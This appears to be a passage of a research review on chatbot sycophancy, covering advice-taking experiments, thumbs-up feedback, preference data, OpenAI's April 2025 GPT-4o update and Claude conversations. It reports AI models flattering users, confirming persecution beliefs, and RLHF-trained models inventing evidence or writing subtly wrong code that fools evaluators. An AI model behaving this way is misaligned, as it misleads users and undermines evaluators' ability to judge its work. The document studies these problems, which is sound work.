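Models' sycophancy rankings can even reverse depending on what a test measures. Ye and colleagues point to two published tests that included Google's Gemini. It was the most sycophantic model in the test of whether models give in to factual objections, and the least sycophantic in the test of whether they validate users and accept their framing of a situation. Different measures also gave different results for the sycophantic versions that Naveed and Fain built. The two versions validated users equally often, but when a simulated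 user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the milder version ended up right 44.7% of the time, about five times as often as the stronger one.

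## How people judge an adviser when they never learn the right answer

In Carro's experiment, trust in a gushing chatbot fell among people who learned the right answers, but not among those who didn't. Most chatbot users resemble the second group. They ask because they don't know the answer, and they often never find out whether the reply was right. They still form an opinion of the chatbot, and they can always see how often it agrees with them.

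### Why agreement can be evidence of competence

Judging advisers by how often they agree with you can be sound reasoning. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) explains why. When two people answer the same questions independently, they agree whenever both are right, but their separate mistakes tend to make them differ. A more accurate adviser will therefore agree more often with anyone who does better than guessing.

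Suppose a user answers two-option questions and is right 70% of the time, while an independent adviser is right 90% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.66

An adviser who only guesses agrees with the user 50% of the time, compared with 66% for the competent adviser. One agreement is therefore weak evidence of competence, but ten in a row are (0.66 / 0.50)¹⁰, or about 16, times as likely with the competent adviser. A user who first thought the two equally likely should then be 94% sure that the adviser is competent, even without learning any of the right answers.

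Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the general formula, in which *a* is the user's accuracy and *b* is the adviser's:

agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If the user is guessing, *a* is 0.5 and every independent adviser agrees with them 50% of the time, so the user can't use the agreement rate to tell how accurate an adviser is. If the user is right 70% of the time, even a perfect adviser agrees with them only 70% of the time, because the user is wrong on the rest of the questions.

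People can learn more about an adviser by taking their own confidence into account. Someone should think a disagreeing adviser is probably wrong when they are 95% sure of their own answer, but should hardly hold the disagreement against the adviser when they are 55% sure. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that good advisers agree most consistently with the answers people are surest of, so this method can reveal that an adviser is more accurate than the person judging it.

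### When the adviser is an echo

All of this depends on the adviser answering independently. An echoing adviser always agrees, regardless of how much it knows, so its agreement is not evidence of competence.

| Kind of adviser | Chance of agreeing once | Chance of agreeing ten times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Echoing | 100% | 100% |
| Independent, right 90% of the time | 66% | 1.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.1% |

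Ten agreements are about 16 times as likely from a competent adviser as from a guesser, and about 64 times as likely from an echo as from a competent adviser. The user's conclusion therefore depends on which possibilities they consider. A user who never thinks of an echo ends up 94% sure that the adviser is competent, while one who gave the echo just a 1% chance at the start, and split the rest equally between the other two, should end up thinking an echo more likely than not (about 55%).

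The second user has done the arithmetic correctly but hasn't considered that the adviser might be echoing them. They expect the adviser to be right about 88% of the time, but an echo would be right only 70% of the time, as often as they are. Their trust is therefore about 18 percentage points too high.

Overconfidence makes it harder for users to spot an adviser that merely echoes them. A user who is right 70% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will expect a competent adviser to agree with them 86% of the time. Ten agreements in a row then seem to favour an echo over a competent adviser by only 4.5 to 1, and a competent adviser over one that guesses by more than 200 to 1.

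Real chatbots sometimes disagree with users, but they may still have a strong tendency to agree. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot agrees 95% of the time, whether or not the user is right. Nine agreements and one disagreement are still about four times as likely to come from this chatbot as from the competent independent adviser, so an occasional objection should not reassure anyone much.

A user can learn much more by deliberately giving a wrong answer. An echo will agree with it, while the competent adviser will agree only 10% of the time, so a single agreement favours an echo by 10 to 1. The Reddit user who proposed weak business ideas to ChatGPT ran this kind of test. It works only if the user knows the answer is wrong, and people have little reason to try it unless they already suspect the adviser.

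### When the chatbot chooses evidence to fit a guess

People can also make the same mistake with evidence that a chatbot supplies. Batista and Griffiths model sycophancy as biased sampling, in which the chatbot picks examples that fit what the user already believes.

In their model, a person has some initial evidence and tells the chatbot one guess about the rule behind it. An unbiased chatbot replies with a random example of the true rule, and a sycophantic one with a random example of the guessed rule. Either way, the person assumes that the example came from the true rule and updates their beliefs in the standard way:

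new belief in a rule ∝ old belief in it × chance of this example if the rule is true

In the experiment's 2, 4, 6 task, the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Suppose people start out 75% sure that the numbers must go up by two and 25% sure that any three even numbers fit the rule. Suppose also that a random set of even numbers goes up by two 10% of the time.

With an unbiased chatbot, 90% of people see a set such as 2, 8, 14 and drop the wrong rule. The other 10% see a set that goes up by two and become 97% sure of the wrong rule. Average belief in that rule falls from 75% to about 10%.

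With a sycophantic chatbot, anyone who guesses "up by two" sees a set of numbers that goes up by two. Their belief in this wrong rule rises from 75% to 97%, then to 99.7% after a second such set. People who guess "any even numbers" usually see a set that proves them right. If three-quarters of people offer the wrong guess and one-quarter the right one, most become surer of their guess after the chatbot's reply, but the group gets no closer to the truth because average belief in the wrong rule is still exactly 75%.

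Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same in general, provided that people offer guesses in proportion to how likely they think each one is, but people may not do this. If everyone in the example offered the guess they thought most likely, everyone would say "up by two", and average belief in the wrong rule would rise to 97%.

The people in the model are mistaken only about where the examples come from. None of them is vain or looking for reassurance. Someone who knew that the chatbot chose its examples to fit the guess would learn nothing from them and would stay at 75%.

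The results fit the model's prediction about confidence. Participants became more confident with the ordinary chatbot, although few found the rule. Among those who never found it, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the contradicting one. But the results don't establish that a mistaken assumption about the examples caused the extra confidence. The task was also abstract, with little at stake. People may hold political or personal beliefs more firmly, so a few agreeable examples could affect those beliefs less.

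### Whether people trust advisers who agree with them

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments on how people judge advisers, with about 50 participants in each. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and chose the one with more dots. A computer adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71% of the time. A virtual adviser with a photograph and a recorded voice then gave an opinion, and participants answered again. About half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual answers.

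In the first experiment, the advisers answered independently. Some were right 80% of the time and others 60%. Overall, people trusted the more accurate advisers more and moved further towards their advice, with no clear sign that this depended on feedback. The evidence is weaker when looking only at people who got no feedback. Accuracy affected how far they moved (p = .01), but its effect on their trust ratings was not quite significant (p = .07).

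The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Each adviser appeared ten times in a block of questions, on which a typical participant would get seven right and three wrong. The researchers set how often each adviser would agree in each case:

| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and agreeable | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
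| Accurate, less agreeable | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate but agreeable | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, less agreeable | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

The inaccurate but agreeable adviser most resembles a sycophant. It agreed with 83% of wrong answers and 79% of right ones, so its agreement should have made people slightly less confident in their answers.

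Without feedback, people trusted the agreeable advisers more, and their ratings showed no sign that they could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Pescetelli and Yeung found much the same when they looked only at how accurate people thought each adviser was. The trust ratings therefore reflected more than how pleasant people found the agreeable advisers, although liking an adviser may have affected how accurate they thought it was.

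When people received feedback, accuracy had the largest effect on trust, but agreement still raised it. Feedback clearly made people's ratings more sensitive to accuracy, but the experiment did not show that it made them less sensitive to agreement.

People without feedback moved somewhat further towards the accurate advisers' advice (p = .05), although they did not rate those advisers as more trustworthy. They may have detected accuracy through their own confidence. At each overall rate of agreement, the accurate adviser agreed more often with the participant's right answers, and people tend to be surer of those. However, agreement and disagreement may change confidence by different amounts, so some differences in influence could simply reflect how often the advisers agreed.

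In the third experiment, all the advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants about 58% of the time, but they differed in when they agreed. When participants were right, the first adviser agreed 80% of the time if they were confident and 60% if they were unsure. The second did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time either way. Participants who got feedback trusted the first adviser least. Those who got no feedback gave it the highest average trust rating, although only its lead over the third adviser was statistically significant. A sycophantic chatbot might therefore gain the most trust by agreeing with users when they already feel sure.

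### Choosing between an agreeable adviser and an accurate one

In nine experiments with 360 participants in total, Jaquiery and Yeung had people work with two advisers and then choose, on each question, which one to hear from. Some participants judged dots, and others dated historical events, such as the first four-minute mile. The table shows how often they chose the adviser named first. An asterisk marks a result that differs significantly from an even split.

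| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Agreeable over accurate | 46% | 51% | 17%* |

The bottom row is the most relevant to sycophancy. In the dots version, the agreeable adviser endorsed 80% of participants' answers, right or wrong. In the dates version, it usually named a year close to the participant's estimate. With feedback, people chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time.

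Without feedback, participants had no consistent preference between the two advisers. Some always chose the agreeable one, some always chose the accurate one, and many fell in between. Jaquiery and Yeung had expected participants to prefer the agreeable adviser, so this result counts against the idea that people simply seek out whoever agrees with them. They suggest that participants may have grown suspicious when the adviser agreed with answers they were unsure of themselves. But participants did no better on average than if they had chosen between the advisers at random.

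### Agreement and later reliance on an AI model

The clearest evidence that agreement affects reliance on AI comes from *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021). Lu and Yin asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of 30 cases, people made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They received no feedback, but could earn a $1 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was right.

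The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly the same way. The model matched that majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group, but it was right on 70% of them in every group. To lower agreement without changing accuracy, the researchers flipped the model's predictions in pairs, one on a case where the majority was right and one on a case where it was wrong.

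In the last ten cases, the test trials, every group saw the same predictions from the model. People who had experienced more agreement followed the model more often. The difference between the 40% and 100% groups was significant for both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, at about a third to a half of a standard deviation. People who had experienced more agreement also followed the model's wrong predictions more often, rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable, and said they trusted it more.

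The model was equally accurate in every group, so accuracy can't explain why some people relied on it more. Reliance must have been miscalibrated in at least one group, but it may have been too low in the 40% group rather than too high in the 100% group. A model that contradicts people on most of the cases they feel sure about could easily discourage them from relying on it.

The model was also not sycophantic, since Lu and Yin set its predictions in advance, regardless of what participants said. Participants had little reason to suspect that it was repeating their own views. Chatbot users who know about sycophancy might discount agreement more than these participants did.

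In their second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases but got no feedback on individual answers. The accuracy was either 50% or 80%, and the model agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the cases. People who learned that the model was 80% accurate relied on it more, and earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect.

When the model was 80% accurate, people who had experienced more agreement relied on it slightly less, though the difference was not significant. This could be sensible, given the agreement formula. If an independent model is right 80% of the time and agrees with someone half the time, that person must be right about half the time and would do well to defer to it. If it agrees with them 80% of the time, they must almost always be right and don't need its help.

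These participants still rated the more agreeable model as more competent and reliable, even though agreement no longer made them rely on it more. The questionnaire alone would not have shown this change.

### What learning the right answers changes

An echoing adviser is much easier to recognise when the user learns which answers were correct. Suppose the user in the earlier example learns that three of their ten answers were wrong. The echoing adviser endorsed all three, which an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time would do only once in 1,000 cases. Across all ten answers, the adviser's complete agreement is now about 2,000 times as likely to come from an echo as from that independent adviser, if both kinds of adviser were equally likely at the start.

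Learning the right answers also helps someone who has never considered that the adviser might just be repeating their own answers. They can see that the adviser was right on only seven questions out of ten. If they assume the adviser is independent, this record is about twice as likely to come from one who guesses as from one who is 90% accurate, whereas the ten agreements alone had favoured competence by 16 to 1.

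In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested how people learn about an adviser's accuracy. Participants first had four conversations with an adviser. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed one half the time and an unhelpful one never. In a fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

The researchers chose early questions that the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Every adviser agreed with the participant in two of the four conversations. A helpful adviser endorsed the two correct answers, and an unhelpful one endorsed the two incorrect ones. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of accuracy and can't show whether agreement builds trust.

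This table shows how often participants ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question:

| Experiment | Correctness feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | — | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | — | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | — | 6% |
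| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | — | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | — |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | — |

The third experiment tests feedback best because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. With feedback, people followed a previously helpful chatbot 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. This apparent preference for the unhelpful chatbot is not statistically significant, but the effect of feedback on the gap between the two chatbots is (p < .001).

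Feedback did not protect everyone from error. In the third experiment, the 67% who followed the helpful chatbot had good reason to trust it, but it led them to give up a right answer they had been confident about.

Without feedback, participants had little other information for judging an adviser's accuracy. They had answered half of the early questions correctly, so by the agreement formula, they could learn nothing about an adviser's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. They had also been confident about all four answers, so confidence didn't help either. Jones and colleagues suggest that this may be why their participants failed to learn about accuracy, although those in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment apparently succeeded.

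People without feedback noticed some false arguments. In the second experiment's early conversations, the unhelpful adviser persuaded them in 53% of disagreements, while the helpful adviser persuaded them in 83%. Yet the two advisers were about equally persuasive on the fifth question. Participants may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

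People trusted the chatbots before seeing any track record. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation. By the fifth conversation, the figure was 90% for an AI with a helpful record, which was not a significant increase, and 55% for one with a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. If the same holds for sycophantic chatbots, agreeing with users may do more to preserve their existing trust than to build it.

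A good record made no clear difference for human advisers. They had to argue for answers they did not always understand, so poor explanations may have offset the credit they got for being right.

### Ratings of the adviser and flattery

In the exit survey, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, a measure Jones and colleagues call reliability. In the first experiment, when participants received feedback, the average ratings were 4.1 out of 7 for the helpful adviser, 3.9 for the mixed one and 2.5 for the unhelpful one. Participants' actual reliance followed the same order, although they followed the unhelpful adviser more often than one would expect from its low rating.

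In the second experiment, where nobody had feedback, people relied on all three advisers almost equally. But their average rating of how often the adviser had been wrong was 3.0 out of 7 for the helpful adviser and 4.0 for the other two, so their ratings slightly reflected accuracy even though their behaviour did not. Pescetelli and Yeung found the opposite pattern, so neither ratings nor behaviour is always the more sensitive measure.

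Even with feedback, people rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the unhelpful adviser's mistakes (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the chatbot had instructions to mislead them. Users of a sycophantic chatbot might likewise discover its mistakes and attribute them to ignorance. They could then trust it less on every topic, even though it may be unreliable mainly after they have given their own opinion.

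Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion, using an AI model to label 3,563 conversations for features such as mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and flattery. When the chatbot disagreed with a participant, the odds of persuading them were about 1.5 times as high if it flattered them, and about 2.5 times as high if it did so in its first message.

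This result is exploratory. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, and chatbots may flatter people who already seem open to persuasion. The analysis that accounts for each participant's first message reduces this problem but can't remove it. The result also concerns praise from a chatbot that was arguing against the participant, so it doesn't show the effect of agreement.

### Why feedback is hard to get

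The feedback in these experiments was immediate and always correct. Jones and colleagues note that people following financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for a result, which may depend on many things besides the advice. Historical and personal questions may never get a definite answer.

An overall accuracy figure, like the one in Lu and Yin's second experiment, is easier to provide but could be misleading for a sycophantic chatbot. The four versions that Naveed and Fain built performed about equally well on neutral questions, but very differently once a user pressed for a wrong answer. A useful figure would have to come from questions on which users had already stated an opinion.

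Outcomes can also mislead people. The user who took antibiotics for a cold could easily see the recovery as proof that the chatbot was right.

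## What thumbs-up data from deployed chatbots measures

Companies that run chatbots usually can't tell whether a reply was right, but they can easily ask whether the user liked it, often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Developers use the clicks to compare versions of a chatbot and sometimes to train new ones. If users reward agreement more than accuracy, using the clicks this way can make a chatbot more sycophantic.

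### What a click records

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a single optional click, and users usually give it before they know how the advice has turned out. The user with the cold, for example, clicked thumbs-up before taking any pills. Laboratory participants also usually rate quality before they know the outcome, but nearly all of them give a rating, and they answer a fixed question.

Few users rate a chatbot's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%) and left 98% of their conversations unrated.

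How satisfied users seem also depends on which kind of feedback is measured. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to judge the tone of what developers typed after a reply. It classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that users rarely wrote positive feedback in the two large collections of chats it examined. By contrast, 79.8% of interactions had a thumbs-up in a sample of 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Who's in Charge?*.

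These figures come from different products and users, so they are only loosely comparable. But people have more reason to type a complaint than praise, because a complaint may get them a better answer. Most users gave no feedback, so neither the typed remarks nor the thumbs show what they thought.

A user may click thumbs-up because the answer seems correct, or because the chatbot agreed with them, was friendly, saved them work, or relieved a worry. The user with the cold could have had all five reasons. Only the first concerns accuracy, and it depends on what the user believes is correct. Nam and colleagues point out that people can be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand.

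A click records only approval or disapproval, so a thumbs-up looks the same whichever of the five reasons prompted it. Collecting more clicks won't separate the reasons if agreeable replies also tend to be friendlier and easier to act on. Researchers can label replies for agreement, tone and other features, then see which labels predict approval. But they still need an independent check of whether each reply was right, and features that nearly always occur together remain hard to separate.

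### When the worse chatbot gets more thumbs-up

Suppose users state an answer before asking a chatbot about it, and they are right 60% of the time. They give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that correct them. One chatbot agrees with every answer. The other agrees with right answers and corrects wrong ones, and users accept half of its corrections.

| For every 100 answers | Echoing chatbot | Correcting chatbot |
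|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 100 | 60 |
| Corrections | 0 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 48 + 20 = 68 |
| Final answers that are right | 60 | 60 + 20 = 80 |

A company that chose the chatbot with more thumbs-up would choose the echo, although the other one leaves users with 20 more right answers.

The difference in approval depends on how often users are wrong and how much more they like agreement than correction:

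approval gap = share of wrong answers × (approval of agreement − approval of correction) = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.12

This formula doesn't include the number of corrections that users accept. If users accepted every correction and ended up with 100 right answers, but kept the same clicking habits, the correcting chatbot would still get 68% approval.

People who accept a correction are probably more likely to approve of it than people who reject it. Suppose a chatbot correctly points out mistakes to 40 users. The 20 who accept the correction click thumbs-up, and the 20 who reject it click thumbs-down. Every thumbs-down then comes from someone who is still wrong. A developer who treated each thumbs-down as a report of a chatbot mistake would count 20 errors when there were none.

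So far, the example assumes that users rate every reply. Suppose instead that they rate 1% of agreements and 3% of corrections, because contradiction gives them more to react to. Out of 10,000 replies, the correcting chatbot would get 60 ratings for agreements (48 positive) and 120 for corrections (60 positive). Its approval rate would fall from 68% to 60%, although no user had changed their opinion of it. The echo's rate would stay at 80%.

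Deployed chatbots also correct users who were right, and those corrections deserve a thumbs-down. Lower approval for corrections therefore doesn't prove that users dislike hearing the truth. To find out how much of the lower approval is deserved, a company would need to know which corrections were right.

### Evidence from preference data

Developers have long trained chatbots on another measure of satisfaction, in which a person picks the better of two replies to the same message. A separate program, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a comparison also records the reply the person rejected.

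In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that people's choices between replies reward agreement. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Using these labels, a statistical model correctly predicted which reply people had preferred in 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing.

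Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply was preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a separate test, crowdworkers chose between a reply that convincingly supported a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves and were not allowed to look anything up, so the test shows that people can mistake a persuasive falsehood for a good answer, but not how much they enjoy hearing that they are right. Both this mistake and this enjoyment may affect how someone rates a reply to their own question.

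A newer analysis from Meta separates agreement with right claims from agreement with wrong ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each reply went along with them. They then calculated how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

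| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing models | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset. Much of the preference for agreement in it could be reasonable, because users who are right should be told so. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may still learn a general link between agreement and reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

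Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three datasets to thumbs-up data, because its voters judge replies to their own messages. It also has by far the strongest preference for replies that support invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this comparison can't show that judging one's own conversation caused the difference. But it suggests that results from trained annotators may not apply to users who click thumbs-up in a deployed chatbot.

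Approval can also diverge from accuracy when users have stated no opinion for the chatbot to agree with. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

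Training raised the share of answers that evaluators accepted as correct by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward used, and the share of programs they accepted by 14.3 points, but the share that was actually correct barely changed. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which was meant to imitate how people check code. It learned to write partly wrong programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. This was not sycophancy, because the evaluators had given no answer for the model to endorse. But they were asked directly about correctness and had money at stake, and they were still easier to fool after the models were trained. A casual thumbs-up is unlikely to be a better test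 of accuracy. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may be different for other models or for users who check carefully.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update.

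OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

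The company says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training the same model without the thumbs signal. The signal plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but we can't tell from this account how much.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to test the model's personality and abilities such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product among its users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company chose to release the model based on the favourable numbers despite the testers'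 impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, choices between replies and how much people used the model, so thumbs ratings influenced both the training and the test. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the update was better for users.

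Unlike ordinary thumbs data, an A/B test in which the company assigns versions at random can separate the versions' effect on approval from differences between the people who use them. But the company can't tell whether people approved of better answers or of more agreement, and one version may also prompt people to click more often than the other.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, after watching early usage and other signals, including user feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback may have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it, though OpenAI doesn't say what kind of feedback this was.

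Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users willing to give direct feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI had published earlier that week, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

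### Thumbs on potentially harmful Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues compared users' thumbs ratings with what happened in the rated conversations. They focused on what they call disempowerment, which covers beliefs that become less accurate, value judgements that are not the person's own, and actions that go against the person's values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could lead to one of these.

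This is broader than sycophancy, but the two overlap. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs through sycophantic validation. In some conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports that in a sample of about 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions.

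The researchers analyzed thumbs feedback using the separate sample of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. A Claude model classified the conversations, and those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than the whole sample, which had a rate of 79.8%.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. The thumbs-up rate was still above the overall rate when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but substantially below it when they appeared to have accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs or acted against their own values.

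This looks like a difference between ratings given before and after people discover the consequences, and Anthropic describes it in similar terms, but the lower rate is partly a result of how the researchers identified the cases. The classifier often recognised the harmful actions and value judgements because the user had expressed regret. For example, some users who had sent messages written by Claude said things like "I regretted it instantly". People who say this will give fewer thumbs-up, while someone who acted on bad advice and remained pleased with it would be harder to find.

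The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it is more worrying. People who had come to believe a conspiracy theory usually kept believing it, so they had no reason to give a low rating to the chatbot that had supported it, and their approval measured how convinced they were.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues had no data on how the same people would have rated a different reply. People who ask a chatbot to settle personal questions may give generous ratings whatever it replies. The thumbs also applied to whole conversations, so a user may have approved of something other than the reply that raised concern. The pattern was the same across topics, so the subject of the conversation probably does not explain it.

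They do not report a similar check by month, although both approval and the share of potentially disempowering conversations rose during the period. Monthly approval went from a low of 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025. Because potentially disempowering conversations were more common in the later months, they would have had above-average ratings even if users had rated them like other conversations from the same month. But no month's approval rate was above 83.7%, so timing alone could put these conversations at most about 4 points above the overall rate.

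The sample may also be unusual because clicking a thumb shares the conversation with Anthropic. The sharing is anonymous, but people discussing private matters may still prefer not to click. Anthropic adds that users probably rate notably helpful or bad conversations more often than ordinary ones.

A thumbs-up for such a conversation can also be reasonable. In an invented conversation from another part of the study, someone with a deadline who hasn't eaten asks the AI to "just decide for me". Two replies recommend eating before going back to work, but one is firmer, and the other reminds the user that they know their own situation best. The researchers' grader counted the firmer reply as disempowering, though a tired person could sensibly prefer it.

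That part of the study tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering replies to 360 invented conversations. The researchers generated 32 replies to each conversation and used the preference model to pick the best. This selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The preference model had been trained to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so a bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have less effect on a chatbot whose training also uses other signals.

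### Asking later, asking more and checking outcomes

The simplest change would be to ask for ratings later. Suppose the users in the worked example learn the right answers and then approve of 90% of the replies that were right and 20% of those that were wrong. The echoing chatbot's approval falls from 80% to 62%, because 40 of its 100 replies were wrong. The correcting chatbot's approval rises from 68% to 90%, which reverses the ranking.

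Waiting to collect ratings helps only if people learn something about the advice in the meantime. The user with the cold would still have seen no mistake, and the Claude users who adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. People harmed by the advice may never come back to rate it.

Companies could instead choose signals that seem to reflect lasting satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) proposes training on "Love" reactions, which are hearts that users can attach to replies, partly because these reactions are associated with users coming back. But people may come back to a chatbot because it agrees with them. Kirk and colleagues also found that people's desire for a chatbot's company could grow even as they enjoyed it less, so regular use is not a reliable sign of benefit. The tone of users' messages is another possible signal and is more plentiful than thumbs ratings.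 In the Google logs, however, the correlation between tone and whether developers returned was only 0.15. Tone also reflects what users think of a reply, not whether the reply was right.

Separate questions would help distinguish the causes of a vote. A form could ask whether the reply was pleasant, whether it seemed correct and whether it saved time. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines how 32 products collect feedback and notes that a two-way vote gives little information about what influenced it. The paper cites a 2023 experiment that compared votes, written comments and multiple-choice reasons for a model's failures. A combination worked best for training.

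More detailed forms also take longer to fill in, which could shrink an already small group of respondents. Asking a random sample of users would be better than waiting for volunteers, although many of those asked would not answer.

Even a separate question about correctness only records an opinion. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment answered that question and often got it wrong, and students in Bo and colleagues' debugging experiment rated two chatbots about equally helpful, although the students' programs were much worse with one of them. Users can report other things more reliably, such as what they believed before they asked, whether the reply changed their mind and whether they checked it anywhere else. Their answers would show when a chatbot had merely endorsed an existing belief, though not who was right.

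To measure accuracy, a company has to check outcomes. For code, it can run tests that neither the user nor the model has seen. For factual questions, it can have experts check a random sample of conversations, including those that nobody rated. It could then compare how often users approved of right and wrong replies, separately for replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them. If users approved of wrong agreements about as often as right ones, the company would know that users were rewarding agreement.

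Personal advice is harder to follow up, because a relationship can end for many reasons and may have no single right outcome. Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest using training methods that account for long-term outcomes and having chatbots check in with users from time to time. The chatbot could ask whether the user sent the message it wrote and whether they would send it again. The answer would still be an opinion, but the user would have seen how the other person replied.

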